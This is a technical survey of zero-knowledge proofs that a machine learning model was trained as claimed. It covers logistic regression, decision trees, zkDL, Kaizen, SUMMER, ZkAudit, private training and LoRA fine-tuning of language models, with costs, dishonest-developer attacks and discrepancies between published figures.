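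‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m.

The prover therefore has to compute only one gradient, over the full dataset at the final weights, so its work does not depend on the number of training steps.

For logistic regression, m depends on the unknown w*. Regularization solves this, because adding the penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖² to any convex loss guarantees that m is at least λ. The developer chooses and publishes λ, and the verifier uses ‖∇L(w)‖/λ as the limit.

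The one-weight model from the start of this report shows how much looser the limit becomes when λ replaces the true curvature. The model's loss on the record (2, 6) is (2w − 6)², and with λ = 1 the penalty adds w²/2, so the best weight is 24/9, or about 2.667. At w = 2.6 the gradient is −0.6. Dividing the size of the gradient by the true curvature, 9, gives the exact distance to the best weight, about 0.067. Dividing by λ instead gives 0.6, which is nine times too large. This limit is still valid, and the developer can tighten it by training longer until the gradient shrinks.

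A rounding error in the wrong direction could make a bad model look close to the optimum, so for every value Tan and colleagues carry a lower limit, which they round down, and an upper limit, which they round up. They also use two versions of the sigmoid made of straight pieces, one always below the true curve and one always above it. Errors can then only make the proven distance from the optimum larger than the real one. On the Adult census dataset, rounding and the sigmoid approximation together added between 0.0066 and 0.0082, nearly all of the proven distance, so the models were much closer to the optimum than the proofs could show.

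They tested the method on five datasets, with 1,000 passes of training for each logistic regression model.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Proven distance | Time (hours) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 44 | 0.0073 | 0.22 | 4.28 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 51 | 0.0084 | 0.38 | 11.66 |
| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 0.0081 | 4.89 | 106.42 |
| Chess1 | 524,287 | 19 | 0.0077 | 1.66 | 138.70 |
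| Chess2 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 0.0080 | 3.35 | 203.26 |

The proof needs up to 246 times fewer Boolean operations than a proof of all 1,000 passes, but only 3.7 to 4.6 times fewer field multiplications, which many proof systems use. Both ratios depend on the length of the run. By simple proportion, the new method needs fewer operations than a full replay after about 4 passes if the proof works with Boolean operations, and after roughly 220 to 270 if it works with multiplications. Tan and colleagues also put their time on the Heart data at about a thirtieth of the 145 hours they estimated for the protocol of Garg and colleagues, but they call the comparison rough, and the two use different proof systems. The method's weak point is communication, since the prover and verifier must exchange up to 200 gigabytes.

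For SVMs, the savings were larger, at about 370 times in Boolean operations and 13 to 16 times in multiplications. The proven distances were worse. They ranged from 0.0072 to 0.061, and only the two chess datasets came in under 0.01. (The SVM loss has a corner where its slope jumps, and the theorem as stated assumes a smooth loss. The same limit holds at a corner if the prover uses any slope between those on the two sides.)

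If a logistic regression model's weights are within ε of the best model's, its predicted probability for a record x differs from the best model's by at most 0.25·‖x‖·ε. With ε = 0.01 and a record of length 20, that is 0.05. Most records in the five datasets were shorter than this, but predictions for the few longer ones could have differed by more.

### Why this fails for neural networks

The derivation requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. Trained on the single record x = 1, y = 1 with λ = 0.1, its loss is (ab − 1)² + 0.05·(a² + b²). At a = b = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, so the formula puts the model at distance 0 from the optimum. But the loss there is 1, while at a = b = 0.97 it is about 0.1. The loss is the same at a = b = −0.97, so there is no single best model to be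 close to. A verifier who relied on the formula would accept a network that outputs 0 for every input.

Tan and colleagues point out that some neural networks, including two-layer ReLU networks, have convex versions. These versions are different problems, and they are usually far larger because they need separate variables for the many patterns in which records can switch the hidden units on and off. Tan and colleagues accept that their technique doesn't apply to networks like the one with 10 million parameters whose training Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved.

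### Can a developer cheat by choosing the seed?

Efficiency was one motive, and the other was a weakness in how most proofs of training handle randomness. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the records, and generates them from a short random seed. In most proofs of training, the developer picks the seed. It could train a thousand models from different seeds, keep one that happens to turn down a particular applicant, and truthfully prove that the training algorithm produced it. This isn't a concern in ordinary machine learning, where the developer has no reason to fool itself, but a proof of training is meant for a verifier who doesn't trust the developer.

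Tan and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regression with 1,000 seeds per dataset. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. Between 1.5% (Heart) and 13.5% (Chess1) of confident predictions flipped under at least one seed. These percentages measure the share of people whom a developer, such as a lender, could single out in advance by searching for a seed that hurts them. The developer has to submit a single model, and no single model would flip 13.5% of the predictions.

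This result is odd because, with a convex loss, every seed leads toward the same optimum, so the choice of seed should hardly matter after enough training. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regression models on the Adult data for 1,000 passes, and all of them came within 0.00001 of the optimum. Models that close together can't differ on a confident prediction. Yet in the seed experiment, also with 1,000 passes, 3.7% of confident predictions on the Adult data flipped. Both results can be right only if the models in the seed experiment stopped much further from the optimum. The attack therefore exploits unfinished training, and a developer who replays every step in the proof could prevent it by also proving that the final gradient is small.

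A proof of optimum vicinity also leaves the developer free to pick any model within the permitted distance. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 such models around each optimum, and at ε = 0.01 none of them flipped a confident prediction. The samples were random, and a developer who chose a direction deliberately could do more damage, so the limit of 0.25·‖x‖·ε is a better guide to the worst case. Among predictions between 0.45 and 0.55, 10% to 16% flipped under at least one of the sampled models at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 the share was 89% or more, about twice what the seed attack achieved, so a loose vicinity proof is worse than no protection for the applicants nearest the line.

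Each way of keeping the developer from choosing the seed has a drawback. If a verifier chooses it, the verifier must be involved before training starts, and a developer with many customers would have to retrain for each one. A public source of randomness adds an outside party that everyone has to trust. The developer could derive the seed by hashing its commitment to the dataset, but it also picks the random value in that commitment, and can keep changing that value until it gets a seed it likes. Hashing the data itself avoids this, but the developer must then prove the hash in zero knowledge.

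The objection is strongest for the models in this section, which need so little compute to train that a thousand attempts are easy to run. It weakens as training takes more compute, because each attempt is another training run.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts records with a series of questions, such as whether income is above a threshold, and gives an answer at each final branch, or leaf. XGBoost, a library that banks use widely for fraud detection, trains many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It builds each tree from the top down, trying many possible questions at every branching point and keeping the best.

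Replaying this in a proof takes a lot of computation, because the prover has to divide the records between branches without showing which record goes where. Melissaris and colleagues avoid this in *ZKBoost* by starting from the finished trees. The prover first shows which leaf each record reaches. It adds up the gradients of the records at each leaf, then combines the totals of neighboring branches up the tree, which gives every branching point the statistics that training would have used. The proof then shows that the question at each branching point scores better than all the alternatives and that the value at each leaf is correct. The verifier accepts if and only if XGBoost would have produced these trees from this data, so this is a full proof of training. The prover can also work on the trees in parallel, because it knows them all in advance and can compute the scores that each one started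 from.

XGBoost also prunes branches that don't help, and the shape of a pruned tree reveals information about the data. Melissaris and colleagues fill the missing branches with dummy questions that send every record the same way, so all trees look alike from outside. To compare their work with earlier proofs, they built a simpler version for random forests, which are collections of independent trees. It was 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, an earlier proof of training for ordinary trees and forests, even though it hides more. The verifier has to take part in the protocol, so other people can't check the proof later. The proof also covers a simplified XGBoost, with thresholds at equal intervals, which differs from some versions that companies run. This simplified algorithm has no random seed, so seed-shopping isn't possible.

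Confidential-PROFITT, which Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues published in 2022, proves something narrower about decision trees. A question about postcode may indirectly reveal race, so the training algorithm limits how much each question in the tree reveals about a sensitive attribute. The experiments linked this limit to fairer predictions. The company then proves in zero knowledge that the tree respects the limit on its committed training data, so an auditor can check this without seeing the tree or the data. The proof took less than two minutes on four datasets, including criminal justice and credit records.

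### Did the data come from an authorized source?

All of these proofs accept whatever dataset the developer commits to. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, addresses where the records came from. For example, a bank might suspect that a financial technology company trained a credit model on stolen customer files. To prove it in the usual way, the bank would have to hand those files to an auditor, and doing so may itself break European data protection law.

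In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its set of records before training. The company commits to its own dataset and uses sumcheck to prove each step of gradient descent for linear or logistic regression. The auditor then looks up the fingerprint of every training record in the bank's committed set. This relies on zero-knowledge sets, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian that lets the owner of a hidden set prove whether an item is in it without revealing the rest. The protocol keeps the data private but makes the final weights public.

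Sharma tested the method on a dataset of credit card customers, with up to 23 features and batches of up to 256. At the largest size, a step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to verify, and the proof was 80 kilobytes. Each membership check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, so checking 30,000 records would add about 600 megabytes and a little over two minutes, which is manageable.

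The thesis also fixes a soundness flaw in the verifier for linear regression, which checked that the gradient followed from the errors but not that the errors matched the labels. A dishonest trainer could therefore use any labels it liked. In the one-weight model, the true error of −4 moved the weight from 1 to 2.6. A trainer who claimed an error of +4 would pass every check and move the weight to −0.6, as if the label had been −2 instead of 6. Sharma added the missing check and showed that a cheater's remaining chance of success is negligible.

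A larger gap is that nothing in the protocol proves that the training proof and the membership check use the same data. The training proof uses a commitment to the dataset's columns, while the membership check uses separate commitments to its rows. A dishonest company could therefore train on stolen records and present clean ones for the membership check. Sharma states as an assumption that the two match, and calls closing this gap the top priority for future work. In the tests, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank and never flagged one that didn't, but no test included a cheating trainer. Even if the gap were closed, the check would find only exact matches, so changing one digit in a stolen record would hide it.

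Another approach is for the source to sign each record. Some cameras already sign their photos, along with the time and place, under an industry standard called C2PA. Balan and colleagues note that cropping or resizing a photo breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but that helps only if everyone trusts the software. Training data nearly always goes through changes like these, so a developer relying on signatures would have to prove the data preparation as well as the training. Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines can't fully verify the preparation.

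## How large a neural network has had its training proved?

The largest neural network with a published proof of an update to every weight has about 12 million parameters. Such proofs cover single steps or short stretches of training, and nobody has published a proof of a complete run for a useful network. Proofs of fine-tuning cover models a thousand times larger, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small fraction of the weights. One system takes less than a second to prove each training step of a network with about 10 million parameters, while another takes 15 minutes per step for a different network of about the same size.

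### zkDL: one proof for many layers and steps

Sun and colleagues designed zkDL, the faster of the two, around the ReLU function. When they tried a general-purpose sumcheck proof, splitting values into bits for ReLU took more than 90% of the proving time. zkDL instead collects the bits for the forward and backward passes in one large table and commits to it once.

That table must satisfy six equations. Its bits must rebuild the raw hidden values and the raw gradients. After rounding and removal of the negative positions, they must also give the activations and the gradients that the backward pass propagates. Every bit in each half of the table must be 0 or 1. The verifier multiplies each equation by a different random factor and adds the results. If any equation fails, the total almost certainly fails too, so a single sumcheck covers all six and the prover opens the table only once.

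The prover also uses the bits for rounding. To divide 38 by a scale factor of 4, it writes 38 in binary as 100110 and drops the last two digits, which leaves 1001, or 9. The first dropped digit is 1, so the prover adds 1 and gets 10, which is 9.5 rounded up.

The larger saving comes from aggregation, which means proving many similar operations together. Because zkDL makes commitments around every ReLU, it can prove layers and training steps in any order. Suppose the prover must show that two differences, a from one layer and b from another, are both zero. The verifier draws a random w and asks for a proof that (1 − w)·a + w·b = 0. If either difference is not zero, this equation holds for at most one value of w. The same method works for thousands of equations, and doubling their number adds only one round of sumcheck. A network with seven equal-sized layers and 1,024 training steps has 7,168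 matrix products of one kind. The prover pads these to 8,192 and proves them all with 13 extra rounds.

Sun and colleagues tested a plain network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, or about 10.5 million weights. The prover ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics chip. These are the resources needed per training step with a batch of 64 images.

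| Proved together | Proving time | Commitments | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one layer after another) | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| All layers of one step | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 steps | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

The often-quoted figure of under a second per step is an average over at least 16 steps. A single step proved on its own takes 6.2 seconds. Aggregation helps by giving the graphics chip enough parallel work to keep it busy, though in theory it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The gain stops at around 16 steps because the chip runs out of memory and has to move data in and out. The prover also has to keep every version of the weights that it proves together. At 32 bits per weight, 1,024 versions of this network take up about 43 gigabytes.

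zkDL's figures call for some caution because its headline result has changed. The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported less than a minute and 20 kilobytes per step for a 16-layer network with over 200 million parameters and a batch size of 128. The revised version replaced that headline with the 10-million-parameter network. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, an undated page by the first author, Haochen Sun, gives one minute per update for 10 million parameters, about 70 times the figure in the revised paper. The minute may be left over from the first version, or it may refer to the proof without aggregation, which took 49 seconds. The revised paper's figures are the best ones to use because it has the most detailed measurements and comes with public code. The 200-million-parameter result is too uncertain to count as the record.

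### Kaizen: a proof that contains the previous proof

With zkDL, the verifier's work grows with the length of training. Allen and colleagues say training is harder to prove than inference partly because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, deals with this through recursive composition, which combines the proofs of many steps into one proof of constant size.

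After the first training step, the prover has a commitment c₁ to the new weights and a proof π₁ that they follow from the starting weights. After the second step, it proves both that the weights in the new commitment c₂ follow from those in c₁ by one step of gradient descent, and that it has a proof π₁ for c₁ that passes verification. It can prove the second claim because verification is itself a computation, which consists of hashing values, checking polynomial equations and comparing the results with commitments. The prover can write these operations as field arithmetic and prove them in the same way as the training step.

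A verifier who accepts the resulting proof π₂ knows that both steps were correct, without seeing π₁. The third proof covers the third step and the verification of π₂, and so on. Each proof covers one training step and one verification, so the proofs stay the same size however many steps came before. The developer also doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, and can hand over the latest proof whenever the model is good enough.

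Recursion is difficult because the prover must also prove the verification at every step. Hash functions scramble bits, which takes many operations in a finite field, and checking that a value matches a large commitment takes even more. General tools for recursion suit other kinds of proof better than sumcheck-based ones, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues wrote their own and use commitments that the prover can aggregate.

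Aggregation lets a prover replace several openings with one. Suppose the prover claims in one proof that a committed table A has the value 16 at some point, and in another that a committed table B has the value 7 there. The verifier draws a random number, say 10, and the prover opens only the combined table A + 10·B, which should have the value 16 + 10·7 = 86 at that point. If A's true value there were 17, the combined value would be 87 and the opening would fail. The prover can also carry the merged claim forward instead of checking every opening inside the next proof.

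The largest network tested is VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and the batch size is 16 images. Lecture slides by Alluri (2024), in *AI Auditing with ZK*, list the results for one training step of each network.

| Network | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 193.4 s | 1,021 kB | 73 ms |
| AlexNet | 474.4 s | 1,255 kB | 86 ms |
| VGG-11 | 882.0 s | 1,627 kB | 130 ms |

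These figures come from the revised paper of July 2024. The first version, five months earlier, reported 22 minutes per step for VGG-11 and said this was 43 times faster than generic recursion. The revised version reports 15 minutes and 24 times faster. Multiplying the figures in each version shows that the estimated time for generic recursion fell from about 16 hours per step to 6, which is why Kaizen's advantage shrank even though it became faster.

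The revision also tests a tree-shaped version of the recursion. In a chain, each proof has to wait for the one before it. In a tree, the developer trains the model first, proves the steps separately on different machines, and then merges the proofs in pairs, so eight steps need three rounds of merging. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16. At 882 seconds per step, a single prover would need 32 days to prove them.

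### Why the two differ a thousandfold

Kaizen took 882 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as zkDL's 0.86 seconds, although the networks have nearly the same number of weights. Aggregation, which combines layers and steps, accounts for the largest part of the difference. On the same graphics chip, zkDL took 49 seconds per step when it worked through the layers one by one and 0.86 seconds with aggregation, a factor of 57. Kaizen still took 18 times as long as zkDL without aggregation.

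Part of the remainder comes from the networks themselves. A VGG-11 with 10 million weights is the version for images of 32 × 32 pixels, and it applies the same filters at many positions in each image. Its forward pass does about 153 million multiplications per image and computes about 150,000 values that go through ReLU, compared with 10.5 million multiplications and 8,192 such values for the plain network in zkDL. zkDL's batch was four times as large, but a VGG-11 step still involves roughly four times as much work.

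The last factor of four or five must come from hardware and recursion. zkDL used an A100 GPU, whereas Kaizen most likely ran on ordinary processors. Kaizen needed 193 seconds even for LeNet, a tiny network from the 1990s that requires several hundred times less arithmetic than VGG-11. Most of that time probably goes into work that hardly depends on the network, chiefly verifying the previous proof. If this work takes as long for VGG-11, recursion accounts for about a fifth of its 882 seconds.

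Kaizen's prover is slower, but its verifier has much less to receive and check. For a run of 100,000 steps, zkDL's prover would need about a day, and the verifier would have to receive 870 megabytes of commitments and spend more than five hours checking. Kaizen's prover would need nearly three years, but the verifier would still receive 1.63 megabytes and check them in 130 milliseconds.

zkDL also assumes a verifier who follows the protocol honestly, with a government agency in mind, and the two sides have to exchange messages. Neither system proves the usual loss for classifiers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that both leave out softmax, for example by training classifiers on squared error, which is the loss in zkDL's tests. That spares the prover an operation that is awkward in a finite field, at the price of a training recipe that few developers use for classification.

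### SUMMER: the largest network with a recursive proof

SUMMER, Li and Fan's system, proves the training of a recurrent network with 12 million parameters that learns to write text one character at a time. Proving each training step takes 70.1 seconds. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. In Li and Fan's measurements, SUMMER was 8.5 times as fast as a baseline that uses ordinary recursion and used 11.6 times less memory.

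A recurrent network processes a passage one position at a time, using the same weights at each position to update a running summary. To train it on a passage of 100 characters, the developer in effect lays out 100 copies of the network in a row, runs the backward pass through all of them and adds up the 100 gradients for each weight. The proof has to show that every copy used the same weights and that each summary went unchanged into the next copy. Otherwise a prover could use different weights halfway through the passage.

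SUMMER arranges the commitments and proofs of the individual training steps in Merkle trees, so that the verifier ends up with one commitment and one short proof. To build a Merkle tree, the prover hashes its items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root of a tree with 1,024 items can check one item with ten further hashes.

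The 70 seconds are not directly comparable with Kaizen's 15 minutes. Parameter count is a poor guide to the work in a training step, as LeNet and VGG-11 show, and the length of the text passages matters as much as the number of weights. However, SUMMER does prove softmax, so it covers the kind of loss that language models use.

### ZkAudit: prove the training, then answer questions

Kaizen covers only the training. The first version of zkDL also let copyright owners check whether their data was in the training set. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit to let outsiders ask many other questions about the hidden model and data.

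The developer first publishes a hash of every training record, in sorted order. A public source of randomness then sets the training order of the records, because a developer who controls the order can plant hidden behavior without changing any records. The order can instead come from the root of a Merkle tree over the committed data, but this has the same weakness as seeds that developers derive from their own commitments. Next, the developer trains the model and produces a proof for each batch. For frozen layers, the proof covers only the forward pass. Finally, the developer publishes a commitment to the trained weights.

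From then on, anyone can send a function F, and the developer returns the value of F on the committed data and weights, along with a proof that the value is correct. The proof includes a hash of the weights, which ties the answer to the model from the training proof.

The tests covered two models, with one example per training step. Proving a step took at least 47.5 seconds for MobileNet v2, which has about 3.5 million parameters, and between 3.2 and 23.8 seconds, depending on precision, for a film recommender with about a million. The proofs are 9 and 4.6 kilobytes, respectively, and take 10 and 6 milliseconds to check. But ZkAudit doesn't merge them, so for one pass over the recommender's 900,188 film ratings, with one proof per rating, the verifier would receive about 4 gigabytes and spend an hour and a half checking. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected folding to make proving at least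 ten times cheaper, but they didn't implement it.

A long run also gives a cheater more chances, because one false proof among millions is enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that this reduces security by about 25 bits, so a system with 128 bits would have a little over 100, which is still far too many for an attacker to break.

They did train complete models in the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs need. On photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, these models reached accuracies of 38.5%, 79.7% and 49.8%, each within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training. They only estimated the cost of proving these runs and did not generate the proofs. The lowest estimate was $282, for a model within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

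The paper's headline prices of $10 and $108 are for audits and don't include the proof of training. In the $10 audit, someone who suspects that the recommender is suppressing a film asks where that film ranks among the others. The developer proves the model's scores for a random sample of films. A sample of 600 estimates the rank to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence and costs $0.42 to prove, while a sample of 14,979 estimates it to within one point and costs $10.59. The $108 audit checks that none of 1,020 flower pictures resembles a copyright holder's image, at about ten cents a picture. The reliability of this copyright audit is limited by the measure of resemblance that the parties agree on.

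To show how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings, the developer trains it again with the change and proves both runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of this at $8,456, so a single training proof for a million-parameter model costs around $4,200. At the rental price they used, $4,200 pays for more than 3,000 hours on one machine.

### Proving that training protected privacy

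Differentially private training limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. The standard method modifies gradient descent by computing a separate gradient for each record and clipping it, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. It then adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients.

Suppose C = 1 and three records have the gradients (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5) and (3, 4). The third has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), and the sum is (1.2, 0.3). Without clipping, the sum would be (3.6, 3.5), almost all of it from the third record. With clipping, removing any one record moves the sum a distance of at most 1, and noise of a similar size hides the change.

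Noise makes models less accurate, so a developer has a reason to leave it out, and an outsider can't tell from the model whether the developer did so. Xia and colleagues describe how a proof can settle this by showing, step by step, that the developer clipped each record's gradient and added the declared noise.

Clipping adds work because ordinary training doesn't need the gradients of individual records. Matrix products give the sum over the whole batch directly, and the other proofs in this area rely on this too. To clip, the prover must account for each record separately and compute the length of its gradient, which requires a square root. Finite fields have no suitable square root, so the prover supplies the answer, rounded down to a whole number, and proves that it is correct. For a squared length of 30, it supplies 5 and uses range checks to show that 30 lies between 5² and 6².

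Deciding who chooses the noise is harder. The prover could pick zeros, and the verifier could subtract the noise afterwards, so the usual answer is to let both contribute. The prover commits to a random number, say 37, and the verifier replies with its own, say 80. The noise comes from the sum, which is 117, or 16 modulo 101. The prover can't steer the result because it committed before seeing the 80, and the verifier can't subtract the noise because it never learns the 37. The prover then converts such numbers into bell-shaped noise inside the proof. The choice of records for each batch needs similar care, because the usual privacy calculation assumes that the developer picked them at random.

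Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi et al., 2024) proved a training run from beginning to end in about 100 hours, but the model was a logistic regression, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. VeriDP (2026) handles networks of up to 11.2 million parameters and proves the clipping, averaging and noise of each step with sumcheck and recursive composition. Its proofs are 3 to 4 kilobytes and take 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of records, as expected, because each record needs its own clipped gradient.

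### Has anyone proved a whole run?

The timings for neural networks cover the following amounts of training.

| System | Network | Proving time per step | Proof size | Checking time | What the timing covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Plain network, 10.5 million parameters, batch of 64 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB per step, with commitments | 0.19 s per step | Average over 1,024 steps |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 15 min | 1.63 MB in total | 130 ms in total | One step |
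| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, about 3.5 million parameters, one image | 47.5–328 s | 9 kB per step | 10 ms per step | One step |
| ZkAudit | Recommender, about 1 million parameters, one rating | 3.2–23.8 s | 4.6 kB per step | 6 ms per step | One step |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70.1 s | 165 kB in total | 20 ms in total | One step |

The longest stretch of neural network training that has been proved is zkDL's 1,024 steps, which take about 15 minutes to prove. Kaizen takes about that long to prove a single step. At 64 images per step, 1,024 steps make about one and a third passes over CIFAR-10, while training a good image classifier usually takes dozens. People have proved full training runs only for simpler models, such as the logistic regressions of Garg and colleagues and of Shamsabadi and colleagues.

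Computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody has proved a full training run of a small network. At zkDL's speed, proving 50 passes over CIFAR-10 would take a little over nine hours on one graphics chip, and verifying the proof would take about two hours. But a plain network trained on squared error classifies images poorly, so few people would want the resulting model. The networks people use for images rely on convolutions and softmax, and the proof systems that handle those take minutes per training step.

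Most of the figures also lack independent confirmation. When Liang and colleagues compared their system with Kaizen, ZkAudit and Confidential-DPproof in 2026, they found no public implementations of the three, so they copied the figures from the papers and marked them as estimates. Timings on shared machines can also mislead. Liang and colleagues' proofs ran up to 70 times slower on the same setup when other users were busy on it.

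zkDL has public code, but Sun has stopped working on the project. On the University of Waterloo page he writes that he couldn't finish the remaining engineering with only a few collaborators, which included rebuilding standard machine-learning software to run on finite fields. He also doubts that engineering would be enough. Next to the 16-bit arithmetic of ordinary training, he considers the overhead of the cryptography itself so large that removing it would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography".

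## Can the fine-tuning of a large language model be proved?

The systems in the previous section update every weight of a network at every step. Developers who adapt a large language model to a new task often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the proof. Xia and colleagues list two systems that prove this kind of fine-tuning. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* presents the other, VFT, but does not name the model used to test it.

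### Low-rank adaptation

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an attention step scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and turns the scores into proportions with softmax. It uses these proportions to mix "values", which the layer computes by multiplying its input by a value matrix. A second step then processes each token separately.

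In LLaMA-2 7B the value matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + B·A

At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only these 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W contains. Every row of B·A is a weighted sum of A's eight rows, so the adapter can't change W arbitrarily.

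If G is the gradient that ordinary training would compute for W′, the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ and the gradient for A is Bᵀ·G. Liao and colleagues compute G first, although it has 16.8 million entries. A prover could avoid computing G because it is the product Xᵀ·E, where X holds the layer's inputs and E the gradients for the values. Multiplying E by Aᵀ first gives a table with only eight columns.

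### What the prover saves

The frozen weights are the same at every step, so the prover can commit to them once and use the same commitments in every proof. For LLaMA-2 7B, VeriLoRA's prover took 232 seconds to make them, and they take up 183 megabytes. Making them again at each of 1,000 steps would add 64 hours. (Training a model from scratch changes every weight at every step, so there is nothing to reuse.)

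The parts that do change are small. Liao and colleagues put adapters only on the value matrices, which at rank 8 gives LLaMA-2 7B about 2.1 million trainable weights, or 0.03% of the model. The saving is larger with AdamW, the usual update rule for language models, because it keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. These averages would add 14 billion numbers to every step for the full model, compared with 4.2 million for the adapters. VFT proves AdamW updates, while VeriLoRA proves only plain gradient descent.

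Even with reused commitments, the prover must do some work on the frozen weights at each step, because every sumcheck that involves W needs a new opening of the commitment to W. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA on sequences of 64 to 2,048 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the time to open the intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The frozen weights accounted for 30% of the proving time on the shortest sequences and less than 5% on the longest.

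Merging the openings would cut this further. Claims about the same matrix from 1,000 steps can be combined into one, as Kaizen does with claims from successive proofs. VeriLoRA doesn't do this, and at 11.5 seconds a step, its separate openings take about three hours over 1,000 steps.

### What the prover cannot avoid

To update the adapter in the first layer, the developer has to compute how the loss changes with that layer's output, and this depends on all the layers above. Each training step therefore runs the whole model forward and then backward, and the proof has to cover both passes, including every product with a frozen matrix.

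Softmax alone leaves a lot to prove. Each layer of LLaMA-2 7B computes 32 sets of attention scores, and each set compares every token with every other. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, that makes 134 million scores per layer and 4.3 billion in the whole model, about two thousand times the number of trainable weights. VeriLoRA splits each exponent into five digits and looks each digit up in a table of 65,536 rows.

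The timings are consistent with this. VeriLoRA took no more than about 0.2 seconds to prove the weight update for any model. Nearly all the remaining proving time went into the two passes, which took more than 100 seconds each for the largest model.

Some of this work looks avoidable. VeriLoRA's protocol uses lookups to prove transposes and entry-by-entry products, but a sumcheck prover needs no extra work for transposes and can prove entry-by-entry products without a lookup table. In tests by Xia and colleagues, lookups took 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time.

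### How much slower is the proof than the step?

Liao and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, training on a single text sample per step. Proving a step took 122 seconds for LLaMA-3.2 3B, the fastest of their six models, and 249 seconds for OPT 13B, the slowest. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. For a step of LLaMA-2 7B, the prover allocated a cumulative 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory, but less than 80 gigabytes was in use at any one time.

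VeriLoRA describes proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than the plain step, but its own timings give a smaller ratio. For LLaMA-3.2 3B, a plain step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took about 140 times as long. Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with VeriLoRA, report a much larger ratio for LLaMA-2 7B, between 5,000 and 11,100.

The two papers disagree mainly about how long a plain training step takes. Liao and colleagues give 1.12 seconds for LLaMA-2 7B, while the ratios in the later paper imply between 0.008 and 0.023 seconds. The shorter times can't be right for the whole model. A forward pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 14 trillion multiplications and as many additions. At its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 would need 0.09 seconds for that pass alone, about four times the longest implied time for the entire training step.

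The most likely explanation is that Xia and colleagues timed one of the model's 32 layers, as they did in their test of a system for proving inference. If so, their proving times probably also cover one layer. Opening the frozen weights took 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.4 seconds for one with 13 billion, although it has nearly twice as many weights. Openings in the one-layer inference test also took about 12 seconds.

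Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds of proving for LLaMA-2 7B at 2,048 tokens, which could cover one layer or the whole model. If it covers one layer, a full step would take more than two hours, and Liao and colleagues' published times would be hard to explain. If it covers the whole model, the slowdown figure of 11,100 is about thirty times too high and the real slowdown is a few hundred. Until somebody outside the group repeats the measurement, "about a thousand" is only a rough middle value.

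VeriLoRA also falls short of a full proof of training, because it proves that an update follows from some text sample but not that the sample belongs to a committed dataset.

### VFT: faster, but for which model?

VFT has the stronger design for handling data. The developer commits to a Merkle tree in which each leaf is the hash of one training example together with its source, license and category. Every training step includes a proof that its examples are in the tree. The prover also keeps a committed count for each category and uses range checks to show that it stays below a ceiling, such as 600 medical examples per pass. Hiding which examples went into each batch adds only about 6% to proving time. But the developer supplies the labels, so a medical record labeled "general" would pass unless someone else has checked the labels.

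VFT also folds the proofs of all the steps into a single proof, merging them in pairs as the tree-shaped version of Kaizen does. Folding 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof for a run is about 4 megabytes and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

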